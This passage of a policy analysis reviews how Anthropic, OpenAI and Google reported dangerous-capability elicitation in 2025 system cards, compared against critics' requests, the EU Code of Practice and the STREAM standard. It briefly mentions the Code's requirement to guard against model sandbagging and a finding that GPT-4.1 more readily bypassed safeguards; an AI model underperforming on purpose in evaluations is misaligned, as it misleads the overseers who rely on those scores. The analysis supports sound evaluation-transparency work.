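OpenAI's next major card after the June post was the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025. Anthropic revised its Claude 4 card on 16 July and again on 2 September. Google published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

| What Stein-Perlman wanted | Next document | Result |
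|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to explain why o3's biology results didn't show danger | ChatGPT Agent card, after 38 days | No explanation for o3. OpenAI rated the new agent High as a precaution |
| OpenAI to say what hacking score would indicate danger | ChatGPT Agent card, after 38 days | No figure |
| Anthropic to explain its RE-Bench gap with METR | Revised Claude 4 card, after 37 days | No explanation in the list of changes by Anthropic |
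| Anthropic to give results for the three simulated networks | Revised Claude 4 card, after 37 days | No mention in the list of changes |
| Google DeepMind to state its thresholds and describe its elicitation | Longer report, after two to three weeks | Stein-Perlman still considered its safety claim unproven in August |

OpenAI didn't credit any critics in its account of the biology and hacking challenges, and neither did Anthropic in its list of changes. Google had already promised in April to publish its longer report, so the June post didn't prompt it.

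Anthropic stopped reporting results on RE-Bench, so it never had to close the gap between its result and METR's. The Claude 4 card, published in May before Stein-Perlman's June post, already had no section on the test. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* of 5 August that its policy didn't require new evaluations, because the model wasn't notably more capable than Opus 4 and six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation hadn't yet accumulated. It ran some automated tests voluntarily. The later *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* has no RE-Bench section either, and it also lacks the section on simulated networks that the Claude 4 card had. Replacing an old test can be sensible, but readers never learned why METR had got so much more out of the same model.

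OpenAI added some useful details in July. It had switched to harder hacking challenges, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, so it reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set to give readers a fair comparison. It also disclosed an apparent fault during outside testing by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Partway through, the agent had started answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and it scored below o3 on the affected questions. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should look for this sort of spurious failure. But OpenAI's stated reason for the rerun was the new challenges, and its general paragraph on elicitation was no more specific than the one in the o3 card. In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman called the elicitation "dubious" and noted that OpenAI had never explained its conclusion about o3.

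Greenblatt got part of what he wanted. OpenAI admitted that it was being cautious and had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice, but it didn't give a probability. SecureBio reported what the agent could do but didn't audit OpenAI's decision.

In a larger change that summer, developers stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, counted four that had done so by late August: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They now relied on blocking dangerous answers and keeping the models from being stolen. A developer that assumes its model has dangerous biological abilities has less need to prove that it elicited the model well, so the change removed much of the critics' complaint without any new elicitation disclosure. It did not address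 their criticism of claims about hacking and AI research.

Criticism probably wasn't the main cause of the change. Anthropic had made it in May, before the June post, and OpenAI attributed its decision to a series of small improvements in models that were already borderline. Both developers would likely have made the change anyway as their models became more capable.

### Models released without a card

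Complaints about missing cards had more visible results. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a card. On 3 April, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, its head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". PauseAI is not neutral, since it campaigns against rapid AI development, but it gives dates and links for each step. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a card on 16 April, a week after the article and 22 days after the release.

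Google may have published the card on its own schedule rather than in response to the press, since it also moved the model from "experimental" to "preview" on 16 April. Press criticism more plausibly explains a smaller change. Fortune had asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, and Google hadn't answered. Google didn't mention outside testing in the first version of the card, but twelve days later it added a reference to "third party external testers", without naming them. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

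The dispute returned on 29 August, when about 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They accused the company of breaking paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, on the role of outside assessors. They made three requests:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on future models.
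- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outside testers, and say exactly when they did their testing.

Google DeepMind told TIME that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" and that this was true of Gemini 2.5. The company had avoided answering the same question from Fortune 142 days earlier.

The parliamentarians' letter to Google is the clearest case in 2025 of criticism producing a disclosure. They asked for a particular fact, and Google supplied it the day the letter came out. The Seoul commitments also contributed, because the parliamentarians took their request from the text of those commitments. The concession was small, though. Google named one tester in a statement to reporters, gave no testing dates, and maintained that it was already fulfilling its commitments.

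None of the three requests concerned elicitation, so Google could have granted them all without disclosing a token limit or a prompt. Stein-Perlman's first review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, shows how little a published card can contain on the subject. He found that Google hardly mentioned elicitation. It had denied the model internet access in the hacking challenges for security reasons, and it didn't mention any other tools. It also didn't give the number of attempts, though he had heard that it allowed at least ten. Including that number would have made Google's testing look more thorough, so Google probably didn't omit it out of embarrassment. Perhaps nobody there thought readers needed it.

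OpenAI refused to publish a card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. According to Nolan, it argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI then tested the model and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. The finding concerned safeguards rather than dangerous abilities, but it is a decent argument for publishing a card even when a model isn't the developer's best. The criticism didn't change OpenAI's position. In August, its *GPT-5 System Card* covered the whole GPT-5 family, including a small model that it called the successor to GPT-4.1 nano.

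Other companies did no better. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but didn't share the results, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card.

### A standard for describing elicitation

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard, which gave developers much more exact instructions than any of these critics had. It grew out of earlier criticism and drew heavily on a checklist that co-author Luca Righetti had written for analysing developers' reports on weapons-related tests. It has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero. Three cover elicitation directly, and two others, on reporting performance, cover repeated runs and alternative conditions.

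| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was the released one, and whether each had its full safeguards | If the developer didn't test the released version, an estimate of how its ability differs |
| Safeguards | Which were active in each test, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try |
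| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling, tools, scaffolding and any fine-tuning | Training data, how testers designed the prompts, limits on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature |
| Runs | A measure of statistical uncertainty | The number of runs |
| Alternative conditions | Results with, say, different tools or safeguards, or a statement that the developer didn't try any | Summary statistics for each condition, or the reason for not trying any |

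McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last row with an invented model. It averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets more time and testers keep the best of five answers. Reporting scores this way would have answered most of Stein-Perlman's questions about elicitation. The standard also covers his main request, because it calls for developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability and what would prove their conclusion wrong.

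Under the rules, a developer gets no credit for information it published elsewhere, such as in a separate research paper. If a detail is too hazardous to print, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the card. This would also partly meet Greenblatt's request for outside scrutiny. Even a helpful-only model needs checking, because removing refusals can lower its performance. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without them.

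STREAM's effect on later cards is hard to isolate. It was written in consultation with people at leading AI companies, so some developers knew its reporting criteria before August. Still, when researchers compared recent cards with the standard that October, they found none that fully described elicitation. Two months is not long for a company to change how it reports its tests, especially if it had already written the card.

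## What the EU Code of Practice requires on elicitation, and who sees it

While critics were complaining about system cards, nine independent experts were drafting EU requirements that address many of the same issues. These requirements became the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code deals with elicitation directly and in some detail. But nearly everything it requires developers to write about elicitation goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, and they have to publish very little of it.

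### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These duties bind a company whether or not it signs the Code of Practice, which sets out one way of meeting them. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

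The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under Article 111 of the Act, models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. So in the first year a developer could send the AI Office a thin report on a new model without risking enforcement, and some may have waited until August 2026 to take the details seriously.

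The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Two days before the duties began, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta declined to sign. Observers expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

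Nine of the original 16 Seoul signatories have signed at least the safety chapter. Many of the other signatories on the Commission's list are small companies, and the drafters assumed that the chapter would cover models from only about 5 to 15 providers worldwide. Signing probably doesn't change how most of the rest test or report. Meta is a more interesting comparison because it is subject to the Act but not the Code.

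### How hard developers have to try

Appendix 3.2 of the Code's final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The glossary defines best practice as what model providers accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond that. On paper, a developer therefore can't defend weak elicitation by saying that its competitors do no better.

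The elicitation techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The appendix gives examples: adjusting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. Since these are only examples, a developer could presumably skip fine-tuning and argue that its other techniques were enough.

The Code sets two firmer minimum requirements. Developers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being assessed, which is close to what Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation. Their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model. If a company plans to sell a model as a coding agent with its own command line, it can't rely on tests in which the model only answers questions.

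Appendix 3.4 covers what testers need. They should have access, as appropriate, to the model's chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. They should have enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the scores. They also need enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that allowed only ten days could still argue that its tests were familiar and quick to run.

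Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, with adequate access and time. A developer can skip this if it searched early and found nobody suitable, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed or released. These standards apply to the full assessment before release and to later reassessments, but not to lighter tests during development.

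Measure 4.1 of the Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for under-elicitation. If a model scores 40% on a test where 50% would indicate danger, the developer has to consider whether better prompts or more attempts could raise the score by ten points. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, and it would be hard to pick one number for every test.

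### What goes into the Model Report

Signatories explain a model's risks to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, and to describe how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model. These requirements cover most of the eight items to look for in a system card, though some only by implication.

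| Item | What the AI Office should receive |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Scores compared across versions, and risk with safeguards compared with risk when fully elicited |
| Attempts | Not named, but the developer must describe how it scored the evaluations |
| Test-time compute | Part of the description of elicitation and of the testers' resources |
| Scaffolding and tools | Part of the description of elicitation |
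| Prompting effort | Part of the description of elicitation, with no explicit request for the number of prompts |
| Fine-tuning | Part of the description of elicitation, with no explicit request for the training data |
| Refusals and bugs | The testers' resources, but no explicit request for what their checks found |
| Gap to a determined user | Details of the safety margin |

For the comparison in the first row, a developer has to describe the risk from the model with its refusals and filters working, and then the risk from the same model with its capabilities fully elicited. A large difference means that the developer is relying on its safeguards. By August 2025 four leading developers had said they were relying on safeguards for biological risks, so the comparison is central for them.

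Developers must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the AI Office asks. Even five samples can expose a badly run test. If a broken tool spoils 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of five random transcripts shows the fault is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If it spoils 10% of runs, the chance falls to 41%. A reader might not recognise the fault, but the samples could let the AI Office check some of the developer's work for itself, which it couldn't do from a table of scores.

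Developers must keep this information current. They must update the Model Report if, for example, a large increase in the computation available to the model undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. They must also generally update the report every six months for their most capable models, even without such a change.

### The regulator and everyone else

Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must explain why the developer decided to proceed, but it doesn't have to describe elicitation, so the AI Office may not see that description until three weeks after the model's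 release.

The AI Office also needs staff to read the elicitation information it receives. In a statement published with the Code, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs backed a proposal to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that the unit's existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. Measure 10.2 doesn't mention elicitation, so a developer could probably comply by publishing a few paragraphs on its conclusions without disclosing the number of attempts, the token limit or the scaffolding.

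Developers need not publish even the summary for models that qualify for the exemption for similarly safe or safer models. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code, provided there is no good reason to think it unacceptably risky. The developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. OpenAI made a similar argument for not publishing a GPT-4.1 system card, and signatories can now cite the Code in support of a version of it.

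A developer could therefore comply fully and leave its system card unchanged. For example, it might raise the token limit in its hacking tests from 2.5 million to 50 million, find that the model solves many more tasks, and explain all of this to the AI Office. If the card still contained one score and a sentence about "state-of-the-art elicitation", an outside reader would not learn that the developer's testing and private reporting had improved, and might conclude that the Code had failed.

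There are also reasons to expect the Code to increase public disclosure somewhat. A company that has written a careful account of its elicitation for the regulator can publish it with little extra work. The Code lets a developer submit its Model Report as a public link, so one document could serve both the regulator and the public. But publishing the account gives critics and competitors details they can use. A company that was reluctant to share those details before the Code still has the same reasons, and it can now tell critics that the proper authority has the full report.

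The public can also learn about elicitation from outside evaluators. Their reports go into the Model Report where confidentiality allows, but the evaluators control the publication of their findings. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to versions with fewer safeguards, with exceptions for similarly safe models. Signatories can't normally delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator that gets a much higher score than the developer did could then publish its method, as METR did with its research engineering tasks.

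### How the wording changed

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The next version, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024), set a more concrete standard for elicitation than the final text. It defined state-of-the-art elicitation as matching the best-known combination of techniques for the model or comparable ones, whether the developer used them internally or somebody outside had documented them reproducibly. For the most severe risks, it would have required developers to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research projects.

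The drafters proposed targets in engineering hours. For the highest risks, the target was 75% of the hours spent on elicitation in a company's largest non-safety project, and for lower risks it was 33%. These targets would have been unusually easy to check, but a company that put little effort into elicitation for its commercial models would have had a low target for its safety tests too.

By March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* no longer included the targets for hours. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) wrote that counting hours seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". They also put more emphasis on proportionality, because some people who might misuse a model couldn't fully elicit its capabilities. Instead of the targets, they required developers to elicit the upper limit of a model's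 current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities. The final version dropped that phrase, and its glossary refers to the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained".

The December definition, since dropped, would have let a regulator ask directly why a developer hadn't matched a better method that outsiders had documented, in disputes like the one over why METR got a much higher RE-Bench score than Anthropic from the same model. A regulator can still ask this under the final wording, but the developer has more room to argue about what the state of the art is.

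Private reporting requirements, by contrast, became more exact. The December draft's list of contents for the Model Report didn't mention elicitation by name. The March draft required developers to "document and explain" their elicitation work for each evaluation used to assess systemic risks. The final version still required a description of elicitation and added the five random samples.

Each version of the Code required signatories to publish less. The December draft required them to publish their Model Reports or similar documents, such as system cards, and suggested a deadline of five days after release. The drafters had already relaxed this requirement because providers complained that it was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The March draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing and reducing risk, which the drafters said fitted the Act better. The document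 they envisaged would still have described the developer's methods and its reasons for releasing the model. The final text does not require the public summary to include those reasons or the description of methods, where readers would have expected to find details of elicitation.

### How much was already industry practice

When the drafters narrowed the publication requirement, they noted that publishing such documents was already common in the industry. A developer that kept issuing system cards after August 2025 may just have been continuing its earlier practice, so the existence of a card is weak evidence of the Code's influence.

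Several of the testing requirements also have clear precedents from before the first draft, such as Anthropic's tests of a less restricted Claude 3 Opus and METR's advice to look for refusals and bugs. The drafters consulted providers throughout and wrote that industry best practice had informed their work, so they probably took some of these requirements from the companies.

The Code seems to draw less on existing company practice for its reporting requirements. Staufer and colleagues gave evaluation reports very low grades on access and resources, which the Code requires developers to describe to the AI Office. The random samples and the benchmark of 20 business days also go beyond what most system cards contained. It is harder to judge whether the Code demanded better testing than companies were already doing, because they may have left much of their testing unpublished.

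This affects which changes in later cards would be evidence of the Code's influence. Scores from a helpful-only model would be weak evidence, because leading developers were already publishing them. Five randomly chosen transcripts for each test, or a statement that testers had 20 business days, would be much stronger evidence. Fuller reporting of resources would be in between, since critics wanted it too. Anka Reuel, one of the Code's vice-chairs, also co-wrote the paper by Staufer and colleagues.

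The published drafts complicate the comparison further, because Anthropic and OpenAI could each read one before releasing their cards. Anthropic released its long Claude 3.7 Sonnet card two months after the December draft, and OpenAI released its o3 card about a month after the March draft.

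## System cards before and after August 2025, when the EU rules began to apply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a detailed report on a leading model between April and June 2025 and another between August and November, after the EU duties began on 2 August. The later reports contain somewhat more about elicitation, mainly in Anthropic's case. But the spring reports already contained much of what looks like a response to the Code, and most of what Anthropic added concerns public benchmarks on which its new model set records.

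### Anthropic's May card

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 already covered several of the eight checklist items. Each of the three risk areas (weapons, autonomy and hacking) has a passage headed "Environment and elicitation". Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots, used extended thinking in most of the weapons tests, and revised its prompts after studying the model's failures. On hacking challenges it reported pass@30, and it watched for refusals and found they hadn't lowered performance.

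Anthropic also reported two scores for Opus 4 on a set of creative biology questions and explained which it considered more faithful. The model averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 if testers took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would have no way of knowing which of the 30 answers was right.

The card contains a possible case of under-elicitation. On a suite of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating, but it suspected that part of the gap arose because it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older model. Anthropic considered a score below 0.6 low enough to rule out a dangerous level of ability, so better prompts would have had to raise Opus 4's score substantially to change the conclusion.

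### What changed in September

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, about eight weeks after the EU duties began. The table compares its system card with the May card.

| Item | Claude 4 card, May | Sonnet 4.5 card, September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Helpful-only and ordinary snapshots tested, with most scores from the released model | Weapons scores are broadly the highest from either the ordinary or the helpful-only version | Added |
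| Attempts | 30 on hacking, 5 on virology, 10 on hard software tasks | Same on virology and software. Up to 30 on public hacking tests, 1 on private ones, 5 on simulated networks | Mixed |
| Test-time compute | Thinking mode, and a chart of score against tool calls for one AI research task | $2 cap, 200,000-token window and up to 10 resets on one hacking benchmark. No chart of tool calls | Mixed |
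| Scaffolding and tools | Named hacking tools, with specialised scaffolding for simulated networks | Same tools, with only a command line for simulated networks | Specialised scaffolding dropped |
| Prompting effort | Prompts revised after failures, with no number of prompts | Same | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | Helpful-only training, without details | Same | Unchanged |
| Refusals and bugs | Refusals monitored in hacking tests | Same | Unchanged |
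| Gap to a determined user | Possible prompt mismatch on one suite | General warning about hacking scores, with no estimate | Added |

The token and cost limits apply to CyberGym, a public benchmark built from past vulnerabilities in real software. The model gets the code and a description of the flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Once the model had used 180,000 tokens, the scaffolding summarised its work and started a fresh window, up to ten times, which allowed roughly 2 million tokens. The AI Security Institute found large gains when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, so if the two organisations count tokens in the same way, Anthropic's limit was below the lower of those budgets.

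Anthropic also reported that when it relaxed the cap and ran 30 trials per task, the average trial cost $1.53 and the average successful one $0.81. Failures therefore ran longer than successes on average, which suggests that a $2 cap prevented few successes, though some successes may have run much longer than the average. A dollar cap also makes models harder to compare, because a model that costs five times as much per token gets a fifth as many tokens. Anthropic ran its more expensive Opus 4.1 without the cap and labelled the charts to show this.

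On Cybench, another public hacking benchmark, Anthropic plotted the success rate against the number of attempts. Sonnet 4.5 passed 80% with 30 attempts at each of the 37 challenges that Anthropic could run. The plot is better than a single pass@k figure because readers can choose the number of attempts that suits the threat.

Anthropic explained why Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on CyberGym in its own tests than in those run by the benchmark's creators, who had limited the model to 2,048 tokens of output and 100 steps. Anthropic attributed the difference to its better scaffolding and looser token limits. It had never explained how its RE-Bench results differed from an outsider's.

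### Less detail on the tests that mattered most

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 couldn't substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks. It relied on harder private tests for this conclusion, and disclosed less about how it had elicited the model in them.

Anthropic reported the average success rate in a single attempt for 23 private challenges, whereas in May it had used pass@30 for its hacking suite. It found "near-zero performance" on the expert-level tasks. If near-zero meant a 2% chance per attempt on some task, an attacker making 30 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^30). The system card's section on these challenges does not show how the success rate changes with repeated attempts or give a token limit.

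For the simulated networks, Anthropic did supply the results that Stein-Perlman had asked for in June. It charted how often each model captured at least one critical asset in five trials, and what share of the assets it took. Anthropic also removed the specialised scaffolding that had helped earlier models, reasoning that the new model was capable enough to work from a command line.

Testing without the scaffolding makes the models' successes more impressive, but their failures are less reassuring because an attacker could put it back. No model captured anything on five further networks, and Anthropic treated this as a "critical gap" that significantly reduced the risk of catastrophe. Running the same model on those networks with and without the scaffolding would have shown how much its absence mattered, but the card has no such comparison.

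Anthropic warned that more tokens, better scaffolding and repeated trials together "may already constitute a sizable overhang on cyber evaluation performance". This is an unusually frank statement that the scores may understate what models can do, but Anthropic gave no figure for the gap.

Some older models' scores also changed between the two cards. In May, Opus 4's best run on a task that involved training a simulated four-legged robot scored 1.25, above the threshold of 1. In September, its highest score was 0.769. More runs can't lower a best score, so Anthropic must have been comparing a different variant, snapshot or set of runs. Sonnet 4's score on the AI research suite rose from 0.365 to 0.403. Anthropic didn't explain either change where it reported the results, and its descriptions of the robot task don't give the number of runs. The changes may well have innocent explanations,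 but they show that a best score means little without the number of runs.

### Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's own policy

Sonnet 4.5's card lacks two kinds of evidence that the May card had: trials of whether access to the model helps people plan an attack, and red-teaming by outside biosecurity experts. The contents of the Claude Opus 4.5 card, which Anthropic published in November, include both again, so the gap in Sonnet 4.5's card does not show that Anthropic started testing less once the EU duties applied.

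Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explains the difference. Under that policy, Opus 4.1 had not needed new evaluations. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 didn't need a comprehensive assessment either, but gave it the stricter safeguards because it performed about as well as Opus 4. Opus 4.5 did need a comprehensive assessment. The largest change in content during these months therefore followed a company rule that was older than the Code's duties.

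The November card is more useful in one respect, because the scores it gives readers are much closer to what the decision-makers saw. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 cards had mostly given the released model's scores. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that many of the dangerous-capability results came from "whichever snapshot scored highest".

Anthropic also acknowledged that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached its benchmark thresholds for automating AI research. It relied instead on its staff's judgment, including a survey in which none of 18 heavy users thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys, in May and September, had four and seven respondents. Anthropic added that it was plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding were not far from the capability threshold. When a company relies on staff judgment, the number of attempts on a benchmark matters less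 than who answered the survey and how well they had set up the model.

### Google's separate report

Google DeepMind promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models became generally available. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a model card and a separate safety report in November, the month it released the model.

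Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) itself gives little detail about elicitation. The dangerous-capability results fit in one table with a row for each kind of risk. The hacking row reports that the model solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges and completed none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. The card does not describe the attempts, tools or token limits. Google DeepMind wrote only that safety results for Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 Pro that uses more computation on each answer, were consistent with the original assessment.

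Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives more detail. For multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests, Google shuffled the answer options and asked each question several times, with the number of repeats depending on the model and benchmark. The report also discloses that Google ran its full set of weapons tests on a "similar earlier version" of the model. Google did limited extra testing on the final version and found no sign that it needed to repeat the whole set. It also took into account an outside laboratory trial that had used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

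This helps with model version, the first item on the checklist. But readers have to trust Google that the two versions were similar enough, because it says only that the difference was not "material". Google also identified its outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks only as "third party evaluator(s)", although British parliamentarians had asked it in August to name them.

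In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi found a "stark" contrast between Google's system card, a brief overview, and Anthropic's, which ran to 150 pages. He complained that both companies still described tests without giving the results.

### OpenAI's awkward dates

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. It must have done nearly all the testing, and probably most of the writing, before they began. Differences between the GPT-5 card and the April card for o3 would therefore mostly reflect what OpenAI decided in the spring and summer. It might have made those decisions with the August date in mind, but the timing can't show whether it did.

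OpenAI had also changed its own rules shortly before it published the earlier card in the pair. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* was the first issued under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. That card already included helpful-only results, pass@12 and a warning about lower bounds, so these wouldn't count as additions if they appeared again in August.

### How the spring reports scored against STREAM

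*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, October 2025) is the most careful measurement of these documents. It uses the STREAM standard to score OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and the fuller 27 June version of Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM was published and before the EU duties began to apply, so the study provides a baseline but can't show whether either had any effect.

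Reed and colleagues scored every chemical and biological benchmark in each report, marking each STREAM criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied or not applicable. Usually two of them scored a benchmark independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one did the initial scoring of the Gemini report. They sent their scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but weren't neutral about their value.

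| Report | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on long-form biology questions |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any benchmark |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any benchmark |

Counting the best score any company earned on each criterion, the three reports at least partially met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. No report even partially met the other seven, which included the description of elicitation techniques. Reed and colleagues' finding that no report fully described elicitation therefore understates the shortfall, because a report that met only the minimum would have earned partial credit. Anthropic's passages on elicitation were the fullest of the period, but they evidently fell short of even the minimum on every biological benchmark.

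One of their examples shows why such details matter. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. The test's creators recommend a harder format, in which the model must pick out all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. When they used it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement, perhaps because both models had reached its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but a reader would have needed to know the harder one existed to see the problem. (The recommended method came out after the o3 card.)

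Reed and colleagues suggested that companies might leave out elicitation details because they could help attackers or competitors, and repeated STREAM's advice to have an independent body vouch for the work in such cases. Their overall impression was that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, though three reports from one spring can't establish a trend. They called for others to score later reports the same way. A STREAM score for Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro would be a much better test of what changed than reading the cards side by side.

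### Why a transparency index fell in the same year

By contrast, scores fell on a better-known measure, an annual index led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that rates AI companies' transparency out of 100. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell by 17 points in 2025, to 41. The paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 40. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

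The index's 100 indicators cover much more than safety tests, including where a company got its training data, how much computation it used, the model's size and architecture, how people use the model, and how the company monitors it. Google and OpenAI scored zero on basic information about the model itself. A developer could publish every token limit in its hacking tests and its score would barely change, so safety reporting can become fuller while the index falls.

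Part of the fall also comes from how the researchers compiled the index. They revised the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average is about 50, so they account for roughly half of the apparent drop. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when Stanford CRFM contacted them also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, and the researchers had to gather Anthropic's information themselves.

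Some of that information predates the EU duties. For its first indicator, on how Anthropic acquires data, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* relies on the May card for Claude 4.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that transparency depends mainly on how far each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. The wide spread of index scores supports this, with IBM getting 95 and xAI 14 in the same year. The conclusion is about transparency in general, though, and regulators couldn't yet enforce the EU duties at the time.

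### Whose list the additions follow

Much of the spring disclosure resembles both the Code's provisions and the critics' requests. Before August 2025, Anthropic had already reported helpful-only tests, repeated attempts and checks for refusals; OpenAI had reported helpful-only results and pass@12; and Google had reported a recalculated AI research score. The start of the duties therefore didn't prompt these disclosures, though drafts of the Code or Stein-Perlman's earlier requests might have.

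The additions after August are fewer.

| Addition | In the Code's list for the AI Office? | In the critics' requests? |
|---|---|---|
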